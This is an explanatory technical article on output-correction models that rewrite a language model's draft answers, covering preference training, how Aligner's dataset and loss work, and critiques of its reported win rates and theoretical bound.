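# Output-correction models that rewrite dispreferred responses into preferred ones

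## Preference data, frozen models and where a corrector fits

Output correction is a family of methods for bringing a language model's answers closer to what people prefer without changing the model itself. In the most common form, a second model, usually a smaller one, takes the question and the first model's answer and produces a revised answer, and the user sees only the revision. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known such model. A related method, Preference Flow Matching, learns a vector field that moves a worse sample step by step toward better ones. Both methods start from people's judgements about which of two answers is better, the same data used in ordinary preference training, and are easiest to understand by comparison with that training.

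### How preferences get into a model's weights

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

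An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Any answer of ordinary length has a tiny probability, so it is more useful to look at the ratio of the probabilities of two answers under the same model, or of the same answer under two models. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over answers.

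Training on web text produces a model that continues text. When Lambert gives the raw Llama 3.1 405B model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it answers George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to train such a model to answer questions. Developers collect questions $x$ with good answers $y$ and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable, token by token, by minimising the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the examples. The model learns by imitating these answers and sees no examples of what to avoid.

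Good example answers are expensive to write, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore trains models on such comparisons. In the standard set-up, the model produces two answers to the same question independently and a person marks one as better. The better answer is the preferred response, $y_w$, the other is the dispreferred response, $y_l$, and together they form a comparison pair. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described the classic recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, collected rankings of model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. Their labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original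 GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters.

The rankings are used to train a reward model $r(x,y)$, which returns a single number for an answer. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training fits $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

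Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to score well on $r$ without wandering too far from where it began. This is the KL-regularised objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also take as their starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

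Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training questions and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference, normally the SFT model from which training began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as $\pi_\theta$ moves probability onto answers that are rare under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the model would move toward answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the reward scores are unreliable. It would also tend to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

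The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add to one. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference, with rewards one point apart. At $\beta=1$ the optimal model gives the better answer about 2.7 times as often, and at $\beta=0.1$ about 22,000 times as often. So preference training, at its theoretical best, reweights the answers the reference model could already produce. An answer that the reference would practically never write needs an enormous reward to surface.

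Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets around this with a short piece of algebra. Solving the formula above for the reward gives $r=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

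$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average is over the comparison pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty remains implicitly through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

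Preference training is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes current recipes that add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and, in some laboratories, a final step that distils many specialist models into one. A corrector applied to a commercial model in 2026 therefore rewrites answers that several stages of training have already shaped.

### Reasons to leave the weights alone

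SFT, RLHF and DPO all change a model's weights, which the person who wants better answers often cannot do. Many of the strongest models are available only through an API. Others have public weights but are too large for most groups to train, particularly with classic RLHF, which uses four networks at once (the model in training, a value network, the reward model and the reference). Ji and colleagues add that requirements change. A company that revises its rules on medical advice every few months would have to fine-tune each model it uses again after every revision.

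The last reason is weaker than it looks, because a corrector also needs retraining when the rules change. Using a corrector saves effort only if it is much smaller than the model whose outputs it corrects, or if one corrector works for several models.

A corrector, then, is a separate model $\mu$ that maps a question and a draft answer to a revised answer:

$$(x,\,y)\;\longmapsto\;y',\qquad y'\sim\mu(\,\cdot\mid x,\,y)$$

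The draft $y$ comes from the base model, which papers also call the upstream model or the reference policy. Elsewhere, "base model" often means a raw pretrained network, but here the base model may have had any amount of fine-tuning. The corrector needs only the text of the draft, not the base model's weights or probabilities. It should return a good draft unchanged.

### One question, five ways to intervene

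Several other methods also leave the model's weights unchanged. A school arithmetic problem from the GSM8K benchmark shows where they differ. Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not come. At $2 each, the 12 bags she needs cost $24. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) includes a wrong answer from its frozen model. The model accounts for the absent guests twice, taking three quarters of 16 to get 12 guests and then multiplying by 0.75 again to get 9 bags, which cost $18.

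A corrector receives the question and this finished draft. Ideally it keeps the correct opening lines and rewrites from the step where the second 0.75 appears. But a corrector that is weak at arithmetic might also take a draft that correctly says $24 and change it to a wrong answer.

Best-of-n draws $n$ answers from the base model and keeps the one that a scorer, typically a reward model, rates highest. If the model gets this problem right half the time, four independent draws contain at least one correct answer with probability about 94%, but the scorer must still rate a correct answer highest. The procedure doesn't edit text, so if all $n$ drafts give $18 as the answer, the user gets that answer.

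Steering intervenes earlier, while the base model is still writing. PITA pairs the frozen model with a small guidance model, which estimates for each candidate next token how well the finished answer is likely to fare against the answer the frozen model would give by always taking its likeliest token. The token probabilities then become

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\eta\big)$$

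with $s$ the text so far, $a$ the candidate token, $Q$ the guidance model's estimate and $\eta$ in the role of $\beta$. This is the closed-form optimum from above, applied one token at a time. In the gift-bag problem the guidance has to act before the second multiplication appears, and the steered solution that Bobbili and colleagues print does multiply 0.75 by 16 and reach $24.

Over the whole GSM8K test set, PITA's guidance model of 1 billion parameters raised the single-answer accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 77.1%. A comparison method that first fitted a reward model to preference data reached 67.2%. The gain nearly disappears when the answer is chosen by majority vote over eight samples, with 85.8% accuracy without PITA and 86.2% with it. PITA looks far stronger on a synthetic path-finding task built to expose a shortcut that models pick up from next-token training. It scored above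 99% on all three types of graph, while DPO scored 38% on one and zero on the other two. Bobbili and colleagues present this kind of guidance as suitable for models with inaccessible weights, but it can't be used through an API that returns only text, because it must read and alter the next-token probabilities at every step.

Self-revision uses no second model. The user or a script gives the base model its own answer and asks it to look for mistakes, which works through any API. One weakness is that the same model that made a mistake has to find it. Ji and colleagues also point out that repeated revision requires extra rounds of dialogue and a longer context.

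The remaining option is to rewrite the question before the base model answers it. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *P-Aligner*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this. To make the training data, they had GPT-4 rewrite 10,000 seed questions along stated principles, such as adding background or improving the tone, in a tree search of up to 20 steps. They scored each rewritten question by having Llama 3.1 8B answer it three times and averaging a reward model's ratings of the answers. The best and worst rewrites from each tree became the preferred and dispreferred responses for DPO, which therefore trains the rewriter and leaves the answering model unchanged. For mathematics, the principles include adding a hint and asking the model to verify its solution, so P-Aligner might send Christina's problem on with a request to check each step. Because it acts before the base model drafts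 an answer, it cannot respond to a particular mistake in the draft. The paper measured the added delay at 108 milliseconds, compared with 5,300 for running the GPT-4 search live.

These methods can be combined. Song and colleagues put P-Aligner in front of Llama 3.1 8B and judged the answers against GPT-4o's on 200 general instructions. Llama won 37% of the comparisons, and 42.5% when best-of-n was added. A corrector could take the final output of any such combination as its draft.

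### What a win rate measures

Most results on output correction come from pairwise judgements. A judge sees the original answer and the corrected one and declares a win, a tie or a loss for the correction. Ji and colleagues summarise the counts as

$$\omega=\frac{N_w-N_l}{N_w+N_l+N_e}\times 100\%$$

where $N_w$, $N_l$ and $N_e$ are the numbers of wins, losses and ties. This is the net win rate. With 60 wins, 20 ties and 20 losses it is $(60-20)/100$, or +40%.

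That figure is the percentage of answers for which the judge preferred the correction, minus the percentage for which it preferred the original. It doesn't measure the size of the difference, so +40% does not mean that the answers became 40% better. A corrector could score +40% by adding one courteous sentence to 40 answers out of 100 and leaving the rest alone, or by greatly improving 70 answers and ruining 30. The wording in papers makes this easy to misread. When Ji and colleagues write that their corrector increased GPT-4's helpfulness by 17.5%, the number is an average of net win rates on two sets of questions.

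The size of a reported gain also depends on whether a paper subtracts losses from wins. On the same 200 instructions, GPT-4-turbo's answers to the original questions beat GPT-4o's in 4.5% of comparisons and lost in 81%, a net win rate of −76.5%. With P-Aligner, GPT-4-turbo won 68.5% and lost 25%, a net win rate of +43.5%. The win rate rose by 64 points and the net win rate by 120.

A swing that large from rephrasing the question is a reason to look at the answers themselves. In one example from Song and colleagues, which uses a different answering model, the question is who sang lead for Aerosmith. The model answered the original question with one sentence naming Steven Tyler, and when the question was rewritten, it gave the same name and added a passage on his raspy vocals and stage presence. Whether the second answer is better depends on the reader, but it is longer, and Lambert notes that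 length has repeatedly been found to correlate with what people prefer.

The judges are often language models, and they can favour longer answers too. Ji and colleagues had human annotators check GPT-4's initial judgements, and agreement between groups of annotators ranged from 80% to 85%. In their helpfulness prompt, they instructed GPT-4 to watch for verbose and redundant answers and to avoid declaring ties where it could. Avoiding ties turns near-equal pairs, where a slight preference for length would decide the outcome, into wins and losses. The usual safeguard is a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts the score for answer length. Ji and colleagues report one for a single combination of corrector and base model, on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, while their main tables use the unadjusted formula.

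## Comparison pairs and correction pairs

Papers on output correction usually describe their training data as pairs of worse and better answers, which can mean two kinds of data. Comparison pairs, used in ordinary preference training, contain two independent answers, while in correction pairs the better answer is an edited version of the worse one. The difference is easy to miss because both kinds are stored as a question, a worse answer and a better answer, but a corrector learns different behavior from each.

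Suppose the question is how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk.

- Draft: "Boil the egg for three minutes, then put it in cold water so the shell comes off easily."
- Edited version: "Boil the egg for ten minutes, then put it in cold water so the shell comes off easily."
- Independent answer: "Ten minutes gives a firm yolk. Start with boiling water and use older eggs, which peel better."

The edit changes one word out of 18. The independent answer shares only "minutes" and "water" with the draft. Jaccard similarity, a common measure of overlap, is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The similarity to the draft is 89% for the edit and 6% for the independent answer.

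A corrector learns to predict the better answer word by word from the question and the draft. On the correction pair, copying the draft gives the right word in 17 places out of 18, so the corrector learns to copy by default and to check the number. On the comparison pair, copying almost never gives the right word, so the corrector has to write its own answer. It also learns to drop the advice about cold water, although nobody judged that advice to be wrong and the second writer just didn't mention it.

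The Bradley–Terry model makes this precise. Suppose both answers in a comparison pair are independent samples from one model $\pi$, and the labels follow Bradley–Terry with reward $r$. Then the distribution of the preferred answer, given the dispreferred one, is

$$p(y_w\mid x,y_l)\;\propto\;\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The formula depends on the draft $y_l$ only through its reward, a single number, and not on its wording. If the draft is very bad, $\sigma$ is close to 1 for almost any other answer, and an ideal corrector draws a new answer from $\pi$. If the draft is better than nearly everything $\pi$ produces, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $e^z$ and the formula approaches the optimum of the KL-regularised objective with $\beta=1$. In both cases, the corrector has no reason to keep the draft's good sentences.

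In practice, a small corrector that can't answer the question by itself will still use the draft as a hint, since two answers to the same question tend to share facts. The two responses in a pair may also come from different models, which *DCRM* (2025), a study of pair quality, treats as a separate category. The draft's style can then show which model wrote it. *MetaAligner* (2024) trains a corrector on preference data of this general kind, using the weaker response in place of a base model's draft.

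### Pairs selected from a model's own samples

It is possible to start from independent samples and pick out the pairs that look like edits. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, did this with a value function $v$ that scores any output during training. For each prompt they sampled several outputs from the base model and formed every pair in which one output scored higher than the other. They then drew training pairs with probability

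$$P(x,y,y')=\frac{1}{Z(y)}\exp\big(\alpha\,[v(y')-v(y)]+\gamma\,s(y,y')\big)$$

where $y$ is the draft, $y'$ the target, $s$ a measure of their similarity, and $Z(y)$ a normaliser over the targets available for that draft. The settings $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ weight the gain in value and the similarity. If two targets offer the same gain but have similarities of 0.9 and 0.4, then at $\gamma=5$ the closer one comes up about 12 times as often. After some training, the corrector's own outputs join the pool and the process repeats, so later rounds include targets that really did begin as rewrites.

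The experiments covered three tasks. The first was writing short programs that solve arithmetic problems, where $v$ is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, a GPT-Neo model of 1.3 billion parameters solved 8.6% of the problems, and a corrector of the same size raised this to 21.3%. The second task was writing sentences that contain a given set of words or facts. Coverage rose from 91.4% to 94.6% on one dataset and from 91.5% to 98.8% on the other. The third was continuing a prompt without offensive content. The corrector reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 52% to 2.6%, with a small loss of variety. The best reinforcement learning method in the comparison reached 3.5%.

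The GSM8K figure would have been 24.2% if the corrector had rewritten only the wrong programs, which requires knowing the right answers. The three-point gap comes from programs that were right until the corrector changed them, about a third of the 8.6% that were right at the start. The selection rule probably explains this, since every training pair goes from a lower value to a higher one. A correct program therefore never appears as a draft, and the training data contains no examples of leaving one unchanged.

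Welleck and colleagues also applied the corrector trained on GPT-Neo's programs to programs from an instruction-tuned GPT-3 with roughly 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.8% to 45.0%, close to the 45.9% reached with a corrector trained on GPT-3's own programs. But they corrected only the wrong programs, so the score could not go down and does not reflect damage to correct answers. The toxicity test is more convincing because the corrector rewrote every output. A corrector trained on the much smaller GPT-2 Large lowered GPT-3's toxicity score from 0.182 to 0.025.

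### Merging candidates into a reference answer

In *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) trained a 250-million-parameter corrector called LMCor. For each input, they collected five outputs from a large model. LMCor receives the input and all five candidates and learns to produce the dataset's reference answer, which was not derived from the large model's outputs. They hoped the candidates would have different strengths, so that LMCor could combine phrases from several of them into a good answer.

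They also trained a model of the same size on the same references without showing it any candidates, a control that most work on correctors lacks. The base model was PaLM with 62 billion parameters, except in translation, where it was XGLM with 2.9 billion.

| Task and score | Base model | Small model, no candidates | LMCor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction (F0.5) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| Restaurant descriptions (ROUGE-2) | 35.1 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
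| News summaries (ROUGE-2) | 10.5 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 17.3 | 23.3 | 25.2 |

All four scores measure agreement with the reference, and higher is better. LMCor scores much higher than the base model on all four tasks. Compared with the small model that never saw a candidate, it scores 0.3 points higher on restaurant descriptions and 0.5 points lower on summaries. On those two tasks, LMCor mostly learned to do the task itself, as one would expect when the target was written independently of the draft. The candidates do help in the other two tasks, adding 3.1 points in grammar correction and 1.8 in translation.

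On the restaurant task, the corrector still scored 44.5 with only the candidates and no source data. The candidates therefore contain most of the needed facts, and much of the ten-point gain over PaLM probably comes from rewording those facts to match the references. Vernikos and colleagues also applied the grammar corrector to other sizes of PaLM without retraining it. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.6 to 61.9, while the 540-billion-parameter model's score fell slightly, from 65.4 to 65.2.

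### How the Aligner dataset was built

Ji and colleagues built correction pairs in the strict sense. They gathered questions from sources such as Stanford Alpaca, ShareGPT and HH-RLHF and kept 27,000 after removing duplicates. Eight open models from the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, drafted answers, and 57,000 question–answer pairs remained after filtering. Editors then revised the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which produced a final dataset of about 50,000 triples of question, draft and correction.

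Human annotators wrote about 27% of the corrections, GPT-4 about 43% and Llama2-70B-Chat about 7%. The remaining 23% or so may include drafts that needed no correction, because the editors left an answer unchanged if it already met the principles. Such triples give the corrector examples in which it should copy the draft, which the programs in Welleck and colleagues' experiment could not provide.

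The annotators first wrote a harmless version of the draft and then, with both texts in view, a final correction that was also helpful. GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat were prompted to remove harmful content, add no outside information and make "as few modifications as possible". But the worked example in that prompt changes much more. In it, a user wants to embarrass someone in return, and the draft answer includes some petty ways to do it. The example edit replaces almost the entire draft with advice about confidence and self-worth and keeps none of its full sentences. An editor that follows the example more closely than the instruction will produce corrections that are closer to new answers, at least for harmful drafts.

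Other projects have made correction pairs differently. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), annotators wrote feedback on a model's response and a separate group edited the response to address it, so the dataset also records the reason for each edit. *Stream Aligner* (2025) trains its corrector to fix one sentence at a time, given the question and the sentences already corrected. The base model then continues from the corrected text.

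### When the editor is the stronger model

GPT-4 was much stronger than any of the eight models that wrote drafts for Aligner. When it edits an answer from Alpaca-7B, the correction repairs the draft but also adds facts, caveats and phrasing that Alpaca-7B would not have produced. A corrector that learns to predict such text is partly learning to write like GPT-4. Training a small model on a larger model's outputs is known as distillation, and it improves small models even without a draft to correct. A corrected Alpaca answer may therefore win because the corrector found the fault in the draft or because it learned some of what GPT-4 would have said, and a win rate doesn't distinguish these causes.

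Distillation can't fully explain Aligner's results, because its corrector also improved GPT-4's own answers, where imitating GPT-4 should gain little. GPT-4 was both an editor and the judge, so it might have favoured its own style, but human judges gave similar results in a check on the 2-billion-parameter corrector. They put the net gain in helpfulness over GPT-4's answers at 14.0%, compared with 12.5% when GPT-4 judged. Part of this gain arose because GPT-4 often refused with a single line and the corrector added an explanation.

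Welleck and colleagues' results don't have this problem, because all their targets came from the base model or the corrector itself. But this also means the method can only find corrections that one of these two models already produces some of the time.

### Tests of one kind of pair against the other

The most direct test is in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It covers ordinary preference training, where the model being trained answers the questions itself and there is no corrector. The researchers built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and used each to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the revision dataset, GPT-4-turbo made minimal edits to Llama's answers. In the second, it judged two independent answers from Llama, and in the third, two answers from other models. The fourth paired Llama's answer with one that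 GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch. Comparing this with the revision dataset separates the benefit of editing from the benefit of a stronger author.

On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, the revisions gave the largest improvement, 7.65 points at the best checkpoint. The best improvement was 4.65 points for judged pairs of Llama's own answers and 2.45 for GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers. The fresh answers did worst in contrastive training, which includes DPO and other methods that raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. With DPO, they lowered the score by 5 points, while the revisions raised it by 0.55. GPT-4-turbo wrote the better answers in both cases, so a strong author alone was not enough. The likely reason is that a fresh answer differs from the draft in many ways unrelated to quality, and contrastive training trains the model on all of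 those differences.

The 7.65-point gain makes the case for edits look clearer than it is. It depends on a training objective that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed, which explicitly raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. With plain DPO, judged pairs gained 4.0 points and revisions 0.55. On a second version of the benchmark, the best results were 5.95 for revisions and 5.35 for judged pairs, and on length-controlled AlpacaEval judged pairs did better, by 7.6 points to 5.1. The edits also weren't very minimal. Average Jaccard similarity was 43% for the revisions and 39% for two independent answers from Llama, so the experiment didn't really compare light edits with unrelated texts.

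When training used only the better answers and not the drafts, training on GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers worked better than training on its edits, scoring 5.05 points versus 2.70 on the second version of the benchmark. The useful information in an edit is how it differs from the draft, and a method that ignores the draft can't use it. A corrector can learn from this difference because it always has the draft as input.

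Later papers disagree on how much the two answers in a pair should differ. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred answers matters most, and that DPO has little to learn from when preferred and dispreferred answers are nearly identical. *StageWell* (2026), a Chinese dataset of supportive conversations, uses a rewriting prompt that allows a change in only one dimension per pair, on the grounds that a free rewrite would mix the intended improvement with changes of tone and length. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) replaces harmful training examples with corrected ones before fine-tuning, which reduced later misbehaviour more than deleting them did. It also compares the corrections with the dataset's own answers to the same questions, but three training runs were too few to show which works better.

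None of these trains a corrector on both kinds of pair, and there seems to be no such test from 2025 or 2026. Ji and colleagues trained correctors on three public preference datasets as well as their own, with mostly favourable results, but they compared each corrector with fine-tuning on the same data, not with the other correctors. The closest evidence is an ablation by Welleck and colleagues. In their arithmetic task, every usable pair has the same gain in value, from 0 to 1, so their sampling rule only favours pairs whose draft and target are similar. Replacing this rule with uniform sampling lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 77.3%, while dropping the requirement that the target be better than the draft lowered it to 62.4%. Favouring similar pairs therefore added about one percentage point, but short programs for the same problem probably resemble each other anyway, which would limit the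 effect.

Training on edited targets doesn't guarantee that a model will copy the text that should stay the same, either. *Reviser* (2026) tests ordinary models that were trained on edit data and write out the whole revised text, using a measure that rewards both good changes and correct copying. On items that called for removing biased wording, these models scored 49.0 and 57.2, depending on size, compared with 69.1 for returning the input unchanged.

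## How a corrector model learns to copy and edit

Aligner's corrector writes the whole revised answer one token at a time, including the parts of the draft that need no change. The architecture has no separate mechanism for copying the draft into the output, so the corrector has to learn to copy as well as edit. Ji and colleagues train both skills with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

### The training objective

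The corrector $\mu_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, starts as a pretrained language model: Gemma-2B for the smallest version, and Llama 2 for the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A fixed template puts the question $x$ and the draft $y_o$ into a prompt, after an instruction to edit the pair "to make it more helpful and harmless". Training then minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the correction $y_c$ over the dataset $\mathcal{M}$:

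$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Aligner}}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_o,y_c)\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[\log\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\big]$$

The corrector's training loss is the SFT loss with the draft added to the prompt, and in Ji and colleagues' code the two differ by one line. Three passes over 50,000 examples take only about 590 updates, assuming the 256 examples per update that their settings imply on eight GPUs.

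The log-likelihood is a sum over tokens. In the boiled-egg example, the correction changes "three" to "ten" and copies the other 17 words. Suppose each word is one token, and the corrector gives every copied word a probability of 0.99 and "ten" a probability of 0.05. The copied words together then contribute 0.17 nats to the loss (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), and "ten" contributes 3.0. Perfect copying would reduce the loss by only 0.17, while raising the probability of "ten" to 0.5 would reduce it by 2.3. So once the corrector can copy, most of what it still has to learn is how to predict the editors' changes.

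This loss uses the draft only as input and never compares the two answers, so with the dataset's two columns swapped, the same loss would train a corrector that makes answers worse. With unlimited data and capacity, the loss is lowest when $\mu_\phi$ matches the distribution of corrections that the editors would write, including how often they would leave a given draft unchanged.

Ji and colleagues argue that correcting an answer is easier to learn than producing one, so a small model is enough. In one sense this must be true, because seeing the draft lowers the best achievable loss by the mutual information between draft and correction given the question, which is never negative. But much of that reduction comes from words the corrector only has to copy, so it doesn't imply that a small model can easily detect the mistake.

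### A bound on the combined system's loss

Ji and colleagues also relate this loss to the behavior of the base model and corrector together. The base model $\pi_\theta$ might produce many different drafts, and each could lead to the same final answer. Summing over the drafts gives the composed distribution:

$$\pi'(y_c\mid x)=\sum_{y}\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y,x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the single term for the draft in the dataset:

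$$\pi'(y_c\mid x)\;\ge\;\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\,\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)$$

Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality, and averaging over the dataset gives

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\big[\log\pi'(y_c\mid x)\big]\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{Aligner}}(\phi)-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)\big]$$

The left side is the combined system's supervised loss, which is higher when the system assigns lower probability to the corrections in the dataset. The last term depends on the base model, not on $\phi$, so training the corrector lowers an upper bound on this loss. Ji and colleagues conclude that this ensures the correction is "effectively learned".

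The algebra is right, but the conclusion is too strong, because the bound keeps one draft out of all possible drafts. If a draft has 100 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5, the last term alone is $100\times\log 2$, or about 69 nats. By Bayes' rule, the gap between the two sides for one example is exactly

$$-\log P(y_o\mid y_c,x)$$

where $P(y_o\mid y_c,x)$ is the probability that this draft was the source, given that the combined system produced this correction. If the corrector ignores the draft and writes its own answer, the correction carries no information about its source and the gap is the full 69 nats. If the corrector always copies, only one draft could have led to the text and the gap is zero. Light edits fall in between. The corrected egg answer could have come from a draft with "three", "four" or "five" minutes, but hardly from an unrelated one. The bound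 is therefore tightest when the corrector changes little.

If the bound is loose, training can lower it while the loss itself rises. Suppose a base model can produce only two drafts for some question, A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.99, and only A is in the training data.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correction, given draft A | 0.20 | 0.90 |
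| Probability of the correction, given draft B | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Corrector's training loss | 1.61 | 0.11 |
| Upper bound | 6.21 | 4.71 |
| Combined system's actual loss | 1.61 | 2.84 |

The corrector now does better on the pair it trained on, but the combined system has become less likely to give the correction. That might be fine, because if B is already a good answer, the corrector should copy it. The supervised loss still counts the copy as a failure because its text differs from the reference correction. So a low value on the left side of the inequality would not show that the answers are good either.

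The inequality also holds for every base model, even one that writes random words, though the last term is then very large. It is a reason to try this loss, but it doesn't guarantee that a corrected answer is better than its draft or that a corrector will work on a given model.

### Identity warm-up

In the first stage of training, which Ji and colleagues call warm-up, the model receives a question and an answer and learns to output the same answer, which makes it an "identity Aligner". In the second stage, it trains on real corrections.

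The warm-up borrows an idea from ResNet, an image-recognition network in which each block adds the output of its layers to the block's input. The layers have to learn only the difference between the block's input and output, and if they output zero, the input passes through unchanged. A language model that reads a draft in its prompt has no built-in step that adds the draft to its output, so the warm-up is meant to train the model to copy the draft by default, leaving only the edits to learn.

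The corrector can't learn from the warm-up stage which drafts it should copy, because the warm-up examples come from the same dataset as the corrections and presumably include harmful drafts. It has to learn this in the second stage.

To test the warm-up, Ji and colleagues used 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data for the first stage. They then corrected answers from GPT-4, Alpaca-7B and two Llama 2 chat models on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two sets of mostly harmful questions. They scored the results with Elo ratings, which are based on pairwise wins; a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. They report that warm-up improved the final corrector and that the benefit peaked at "10k to 50k". Since 50k would be the entire dataset, they probably meant 10% to 50%, or 5,000 to 25,000 examples. They add that finding the right proportion is difficult and requires more training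 runs.

The ablation doesn't show why warm-up helps. Practice in copying should mainly make the corrector better at leaving good drafts unchanged, but ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness don't measure that. The extra stage may also help because the corrector sees more examples of the template and of the kind of text it will write.

### A direction for "how much to change"

Ji and colleagues then searched the 7-billion-parameter corrector for an internal signal that separates copying from correcting. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Certain directions in the space of hidden states often correspond to recognisable properties of the text, and researchers can find them by comparing hidden states from two contrasting situations.

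The comparison here used pairs of questions and drafts. The corrector first wrote a correction for each pair. Ji and colleagues then ran it twice more on the same pair. In one run, the text written so far was the first $k$ tokens of the draft, as if the corrector were copying. In the other run, it was the first $k$ tokens of the correction. They took the normalised differences between the two hidden states over many values of $k$ and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences vary most. This direction is the correction vector $V_c$. (In Ji and colleagues' formulas, the labels for the two runs seem to have changed places, which could affect only the sign of the vector.)

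Ji and colleagues projected the corrector's hidden states onto the vector at every layer while it wrote its first 20 tokens, to see where in the network the vector is active. The projections differed mainly in the early layers between an example where the corrector made substantial changes and one where it mostly copied. "Early" refers to depth in the network, since every output token passes through all the layers. They infer that the early layers determine how much to change, based on the quality of the draft, and that the middle and late layers carry this out. Two examples are very little evidence for how the corrector works in general.

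The steering experiment is stronger, because it intervenes on the model. Ji and colleagues added $\alpha V_c$ to the hidden states while the corrector was writing, with $\alpha$ between about −1 and 0.5, and measured how far the output moved from the draft. Their measure is the Levenshtein ratio:

$$D_L(a,c)=\frac{L(a,c)}{|a|}$$

Here $L(a,c)$ is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft $a$ into the output $c$, and $|a|$ is the draft's length in tokens. The one-word egg correction has a ratio of about 0.06. The average ratio over a set of questions rose almost linearly with $\alpha$ ($R^2 \approx 0.93$).

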